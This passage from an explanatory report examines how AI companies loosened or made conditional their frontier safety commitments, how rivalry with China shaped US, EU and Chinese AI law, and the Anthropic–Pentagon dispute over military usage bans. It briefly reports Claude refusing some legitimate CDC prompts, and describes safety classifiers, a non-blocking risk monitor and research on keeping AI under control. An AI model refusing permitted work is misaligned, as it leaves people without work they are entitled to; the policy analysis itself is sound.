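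The policy adds that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. But it also says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its rules because it expected that a careless rival would force it to choose between pausing and continuing.

### What Anthropic's promises now depend on

An appendix to the policy lists the cases in which competitors' conduct determines what Anthropic must do. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That happens if AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause.

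| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay if necessary |
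| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a close race between hostile competitors as especially dangerous, because the leader can't slow down much for safety without losing its lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover, but that leaves the decision to the company.

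*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. The company's 2025 policy would have required a set of safeguards for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, but under the current policy, whether Anthropic must delay depends partly on its competitors. In the filing, Anthropic added only that it was "evaluating the implications".

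Anthropic has made it harder for itself to use competitors as an excuse. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that others already pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with their models and protections. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision. These rules would leave a record of who made the decision and why, though they don't prevent a bad one.

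### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models' risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the high and critical levels but applied them to a model's capabilities. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with high capability, and also during development if the capability is critical. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and now addresses it through other policies.

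A new clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

The clause applies wherever that developer is based, so a release by DeepSeek in China or Meta in California could trigger it. In its submission to the US government a month earlier, OpenAI had used China as an argument for lighter regulation, but it did not do so when explaining its own safety rules to the public.

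In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. That promise would reduce the danger of a race, whereas the 2025 clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival.

### Google's pledge and its safety framework

In June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose broke international law or human rights principles.

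On 4 February 2025, Google removed this list from its AI principles. It promised instead human oversight, checks on its projects, and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was taking place in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead.

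This is the clearest case of a company citing rivalry between states when it dropped a commitment, although the executives named no rival country. The timing fits their explanation, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model two weeks earlier and alarmed American politicians and investors. But Google also had commercial reasons to drop the pledge, which could cost it contracts that its domestic competitors were free to seek. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. The timing therefore doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

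Removing the pledge also matters for the use claim, because Google no longer publicly rules out supplying governments with AI for weapons. Companies can still set limits in individual contracts, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

On the same day, Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, said the laboratory might pause development or deployment if a model approached a dangerous capability before protections were ready. The second recommends stronger security for some capabilities, but says that Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The stated reason is that some protections achieve little for society unless everyone adopts them. That is true of securing a model against theft, since a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere. It is a weaker reason for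 skipping a test that might reveal a danger specific to Google's model.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI had no comparable frameworks before Seoul, so publishing one was a step towards safety. In February 2025 Meta said it would not release a model that posed a high risk of certain catastrophic attacks, and would stop developing one whose risk was critical, unless it could reduce the risk. But Meta judges risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, and its model may not meet that test if a rival has already published one that gives attackers the same help. Meta's limit can therefore loosen as competitors release more dangerous models, even though its framework has no clause like OpenAI's.

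xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. The August version includes a measurable target, that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in a test. That is a fixed number rather than a comparison with other companies' models. A fixed number is easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, though a company can still choose an easy test.

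### The reasons companies gave

The table below lists the seven main changes that loosened a commitment or made it depend on others.

| Change | Main reason given | Does it cite rivalry between states? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: less frequent full tests | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | No |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | No |
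| Anthropic, May 2025: no required defence against sophisticated insiders | Theft was not the main danger at that level | No |
| Google, February 2025: no pledge on weapons and surveillance | Democracies should lead in a global competition | Yes, without naming a country |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: measures may depend on others | Some protections work only if widely adopted | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025: requirements may fall if a rival is careless | A careless release raises the danger for everyone | No |
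| Anthropic, February 2026: strictest protections become recommendations | One company cannot contain the risk alone, and some rules were unclear or unworkable | Only indirectly |

The companies directly cited rivalry between states for only one of the seven changes. For three others, they cited the conduct of other developers, without distinguishing foreign companies from domestic ones. They justified the remaining three by pointing to better evidence about the danger or to rules that had proved impractical.

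Rivalry with China may have influenced Anthropic indirectly, through the political climate the company complained about. American politicians often cite China to justify their emphasis on competitiveness. If that emphasis delayed safety laws, and the lack of laws led Anthropic to loosen its policy, then the rivalry contributed to the change. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with this account, but the company doesn't attribute the new climate to China.

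Anthropic's formal rules refer only to competitors in general, but its chief executive has written more directly about rivalry between states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so geopolitical rivalry does affect how much restraint he is willing to consider. He also calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real".

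The formal policy mentions foreign states mainly as actors that might steal AI models. Anthropic recommends that AI companies protect their most capable models from theft, even by teams backed by leading states. Rivalry between states can therefore be a reason to strengthen safeguards as well as to weaken them, especially when a safeguard also protects a company's trade secrets.

### Whether a conditional promise is worth having

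Defenders of these clauses argue that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. Whether they are right depends on how the others respond. Suppose three companies each run an independent 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 49%. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 36%. But if the other two take over its customers and rush, so that each now runs a 30% risk, the chance rises to 51%.

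Anthropic's own history suggests that competitors sometimes respond to its safety commitments by becoming more careful. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Amodei says this happens partly because Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in it. If Anthropic's example is that influential, its restraint achieves more than its 2026 policy rewrite implies, but weakening its commitments could also influence others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

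GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. This is the other main defence of rewriting commitments, because people have more reason to believe a promise that a company is able to keep. A conditional promise can also encourage restraint, because each company can offer to be careful if the others are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is sustained in much the same way.

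Making safety commitments conditional on competitors' behavior works only if companies can see what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. It also asks for "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor is safe, so a single secretive company could prevent the condition from being met. American companies keep secrets too, so that company need not be Chinese.

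If two companies both adopt OpenAI's clause, each promises to remain more protective than the other, so neither can give the other a reason to lower its safeguards. Critics therefore overstate the problem with this clause when they reply that a condition each company can invoke binds none of them. However, the least careful company, if it has made no such promise, still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and that company's block 50%. OpenAI could then lower its standard to just above 50%, provided that it judged the overall risk to be no worse.

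The criticism applies better to Google DeepMind's wording, which sets no minimum and doesn't specify how many others must adopt similar measures. It also applies somewhat to Anthropic's policy, because the company itself decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

### Commitments that became stricter

Companies have also added commitments during this period of rivalry. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it added one for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May 2025 it activated its third level of protections, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests and answers about dangerous weapons. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally.

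The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy also added a requirement that the company publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. A July change loosened the rules on internal sharing, so Anthropic must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees rather than to all regular staff.

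Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals early. It planned to build a system by January 2027 that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this work in October 2026, though Anthropic itself assessed whether it had met the goal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another new goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI research should proceed.

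On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went beyond its written duties. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed the model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which need not slow research inside the company.

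Amodei presented Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral, taken without waiting for competitors. The company may also have had other motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes mounting criticism from the AI safety community and reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm, but they might react differently to a year-long one.

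### Scores, and what happens inside the companies

Comparing published policies won't show whether a company ignores a strict policy or goes on testing as before after loosening one. Researchers have tried to assess what companies actually do by scoring them on what they disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company that keeps good security measures secret still gets a low score, so these figures measure disclosure as well as compliance.

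In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 52%, which suggests that much of the weakness does not come from criteria that are impossible to meet. Neither study can show whether foreign rivalry lowered the scores, because neither compares companies that face it with companies that don't.

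Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Such disclosures are useful, but outsiders can't tell whether they are complete.

Outside evaluators can learn more when a company shares more with them than it publishes. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report along with extensive unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold for automated research. The public report had put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated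 from the private version that the factor was 1.97, just short of the doubling that the policy's threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

Readers can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is understandable when companies are competing, but Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what it knows about its competitors. If they are equally secretive, Anthropic will seldom have the evidence that would oblige it to wait.

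## How rivalry has shaped AI law in the United States, China and the European Union

AI companies have rarely cited foreign rivals when loosening their own safety rules, but American politicians often cite them when arguing about AI law. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style rules. Evidence on whether such arguments changed the law includes the reasons governments wrote into their legal texts, who wanted each change, and when they began asking for it.

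### The order Trump revoked on his first day

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it without asking Congress. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

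The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, on subjects from offshore drilling to prescription drug prices. Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". He gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order and did not mention China.

Trump had promised the repeal more than a year earlier, and his promise was about speech and innovation. At a December 2023 rally in Iowa, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), he linked it to a ban on using AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 complained that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In the wider debate, the Washington Examiner reports, critics also thought the order might cost the United States its dominance over rivals such as China.

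DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump had announced the decision a year before, so R1 can't have caused it, but Sacks used the Chinese model's success to defend it afterwards.

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" official policy and required officials to find and undo any measures under Biden's order that stood in the way. Abiri reads the new order as explicitly tying deregulation to outpacing China. The text names no country, though a policy of dominance implies rivals.

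### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this with the space race. Under the plan, agencies should consider a US state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money, and make sure that consumer-protection investigations begun under Biden do not "unduly burden AI innovation". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published an extract that includes the opening, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, has the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

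The same plan proposes a safety research programme on keeping AI systems under control and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It justifies this partly on military grounds, since armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* adds that the administration wanted government tests of frontier models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. So military competition gave officials a reason to fund safety research even as they used the race to argue against regulation.

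In December 2025 Trump criticized the AI laws that states had begun to pass. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's own borders.

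Those three objections would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Companies had also been asking for federal action. Abiri records that in March 2025 Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and that OpenAI complained of a "patchwork" of rules. Both companies would save money under a single weak standard, whoever their foreign competitors were.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. The only law he named was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms rather than catastrophic risk. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against that law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Trump also told officials to look for laws that might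 unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and disclosure is a large part of what state laws on frontier models require.

### The state laws that passed anyway

Supporters of a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation argued that without it the United States would lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. The argument about China evidently did not decide the vote, even among politicians who wanted to beat China.

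California had already tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the danger of their uses. California also had an interest in keeping AI companies in the state. The veto is therefore weak evidence that fear of China stopped the bill.

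In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, days after Trump's order against state regulation. The two laws make some of the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. They mostly require companies to disclose how they address catastrophic risk, and neither has a general system for approving models before release.

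California and New York faced the same Chinese competition as the federal government and still added rules, so rivalry with China does not force American lawmakers to deregulate. It may have helped weaken the rules, though, since California's SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

### A signing called off

In spring 2026 the Trump administration came close to setting up a system for testing AI models. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies access to such models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support.

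Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he did not want to endanger the American lead and told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody." Of the American decisions described here, this one has the most direct link to China.

But Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, telephoned Trump that day to try to change his mind, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Kahn recounts that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had said he would not oppose it. He now warned that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Sacks believes that regulation could end the United States' lead over China, but his three objections would also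 appeal to anyone who simply disliked regulation. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop frontier models.

Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. That might explain a new date, but not Trump's complaint about the order's contents.

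Trump signed an order after all on 2 June. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Little else seems to have changed, since *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Trump, 2026, Federal Register) rules out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which dealt with Sacks's first worry, at least formally.

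Trump refused to sign on 21 May but signed on 2 June. China was no weaker a rival by then, so rivalry alone can't explain the change. Rivalry might explain the shorter review, since someone who thinks China is only months behind would worry much more about a 90-day delay than a 30-day one. But a company losing sales during the review would also prefer 30 days. Trump was under pressure in the opposite direction too, as more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. At most, this episode shows that the China argument helped to delay and perhaps shorten a voluntary review. The United States still ended up with a new federal testing scheme.

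### The European Union's delay

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing the duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The proposal would allow a delay until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

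The Commission explained the delay by pointing out that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and that many member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Those problems would have justified some delay even without foreign competition.

The Commission also presented the proposal as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules, two months after dozens of European executives had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission needed more time because the standards were late, but concern about competitiveness helps explain why it was so willing to delay.

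Much of that competition was with the United States, an ally. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to loosen their rules. European officials mainly feared that their companies would end up buying AI from abroad instead of selling it. This economic rivalry is very different from a race in which each side accepts a greater risk of catastrophe in order to win.

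The delay also had little to do with frontier models. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include assessing the most powerful ones for serious risks, had begun in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone them. Those with most to lose from the delay were job applicants, borrowers and others subject to decisions made with the help of AI.

### What China requires of its developers

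China was early to adopt binding rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Its Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, before Biden signed his order and a year before the EU's law came into force. Even so, American companies that lobby against regulation often suggest that China has little intention of regulating AI.

The government did soften these rules. According to Abiri, the final version dropped the draft's requirement that every service be licensed before launch, as well as its unrealistic standard of accuracy. Companies must still register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

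Abiri sees this as a Chinese version of trading safety for speed, though he concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. Economic modernisation is another plausible motive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that this is mainly what the Chinese government wants from AI. A government with that aim would also drop a rule that kept useful products off the market, whatever the United States was doing.

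Even after the softening, Chinese officials have more legal control over the launch of a public chatbot than American federal officials do, but they use much of it for censorship. A check for forbidden political content does not reveal whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Interim Measures also cover services for the public rather than research inside a company.

Chinese work on frontier risks has been mostly voluntary. Zhipu AI was one of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a set of domestic safety commitments that December. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Chinese experts, with government support, founded a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier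 risks, including loss of control over AI. These steps raise the same doubts as American companies' promises, since developers can ignore them without breaking the law.

A developer would provide better evidence of caution by giving up some capability, since one that cared only about catching up would not do so. For example, the developer might remove material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, knowing that the model would then score lower on hacking tests.

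Such a step would make more sense for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't monitor an open-weight model's users or add protections after release. But it would offer only limited protection, since users could train the missing knowledge back in.

China's record suggests that it regulates what the public sees and leaves catastrophic risk largely to its companies, so the premise that it will ignore safety doesn't fit. Some of those companies have made voluntary commitments, and American federal policy on catastrophic risk has also been largely voluntary.

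### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and argues that China is not racing to AGI. He and Loke point out that its leaders have not made AGI a national target and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race is among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

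According to a Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Beijing has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project on the American scale would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

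The article also recounts a 2017 episode, reported by the New Yorker, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was just trying to sell them something.

People who consider the competition real can accept most of these facts. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it his company's main objective. China may also be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to stake everything on computing power. If that is the reason, China's restraint could end when it gets more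 chips.

Aschenbrenner's warning likewise concerns what might happen once the Chinese leadership understands what AGI could do. China's current plans can't refute that prediction, but they are a poor reason to drop safety rules now. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the competition and its risks are real but that key parts of the American account deserve closer scrutiny.

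American talk of a race could change Chinese policy, as Rendall and colleagues fear. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is thin evidence, but it suggests how American rhetoric could weaken safety in China without any change in Chinese law.

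### Abiri's case against deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing to lead in AI, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win. He thinks this "Regulation Sacrifice" could work only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and the extra speed makes the country more secure overall.

He disputes the first condition by citing a measure on which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that permanently gives up a safety rule may therefore gain an advantage that lasts less than a year. He also argues that deregulation would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons made with the help of AI, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. A rival's models would become more dangerous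 at about the same time because the technology spreads fast.

The most serious reply is that a lead could last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that some strategists expect AI to do most AI research soon. Whoever reached that point first would then improve faster than everyone else, so a lead of a few months would grow. If they are right, the rapid catching-up of 2024 is weak evidence about the period that matters most. But this scenario also faces Katzke and Futerman's objection that methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement.

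The dates of American and Chinese rule changes don't fit very well with the suggestion in Abiri's title that each country's deregulation drives the other's. China softened its generative AI rules in July 2023, three months before the United States tightened its own. In 2025 the United States loosened its rules while China, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, was strengthening AI governance. Each government may have responded to its own idea of the race, but so far neither has clearly matched the other's legal changes.

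### Rivalry as a cause and as an argument

Rivalry with China is not enough on its own to make governments drop safety rules, since some American leaders who believed in the rivalry still supported such rules. Biden's officials were preoccupied with reaching AGI before China, yet they wrote the 2023 order. GZERO Media reports that in the 2024 election Kamala Harris promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century, on a platform that called for more regulation of technology. Biden's government responded to the rivalry mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which did not require weaker safety rules at home.

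The Trump administration has deregulated in many fields where nobody invokes a race. The Action Plan's instruction to remove rules that hinder AI cites a general order on deregulation from January 2025. Trump would therefore probably have loosened AI rules to some extent even if China had been far behind.

Still, an argument can change the law even if the people making it have other motives. Suppose a company wants to avoid the cost of testing and tells a senator that a bill requiring tests would help China. If the senator votes against the bill for that reason, belief in the rivalry was a cause of the vote, although the company's motive was commercial. Samm Sacks describes what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Senate's vote on state AI laws shows that this is an exaggeration, but companies would hardly keep paying for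 advertisements that invoke China if they thought the argument had no effect.

Transformer's account of this lobbying is detailed, though the publication's main funder also supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy towards China. The article shows that people have used the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies, so the rivalry alone doesn't determine which policy a government should choose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chips so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

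## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

A company that sells AI to a government can write limits into the contract that no legislature has passed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove two such limits from its military terms. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. The dispute bears on the use claim because a particular safeguard blocked something a government demanded. It is also unusually well documented because the lawsuits that followed made many emails and memos public.

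### The contract and its two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 it made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and it made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic never objected to military work as such.

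Judge Rita Lin described Anthropic's terms in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National security agencies used a version of the model called Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for the public. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. Throughout, Anthropic banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack people without human control.

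Both bans were usage restrictions, so only the contract enforced them. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an official had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

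Trained refusals are a separate safeguard, and they did interfere with some government work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

For two years the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months while the bans were in force and cleared the company to support top-secret projects.

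### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

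On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential for national defence.

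Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

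The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The government holds that elected leaders and their appointees should decide on any legal use of AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

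A supplier's limits can also give it more influence than an ordinary contract term would. An army that has built a model into its planning software can't replace it quickly. Even after breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. A commander under attack doesn't have time to wait for a company's approval. Judge Lin noted, however, that Anthropic was offering to relax the bans in particular cases, and she found no evidence that it had asked for any other role in operations.

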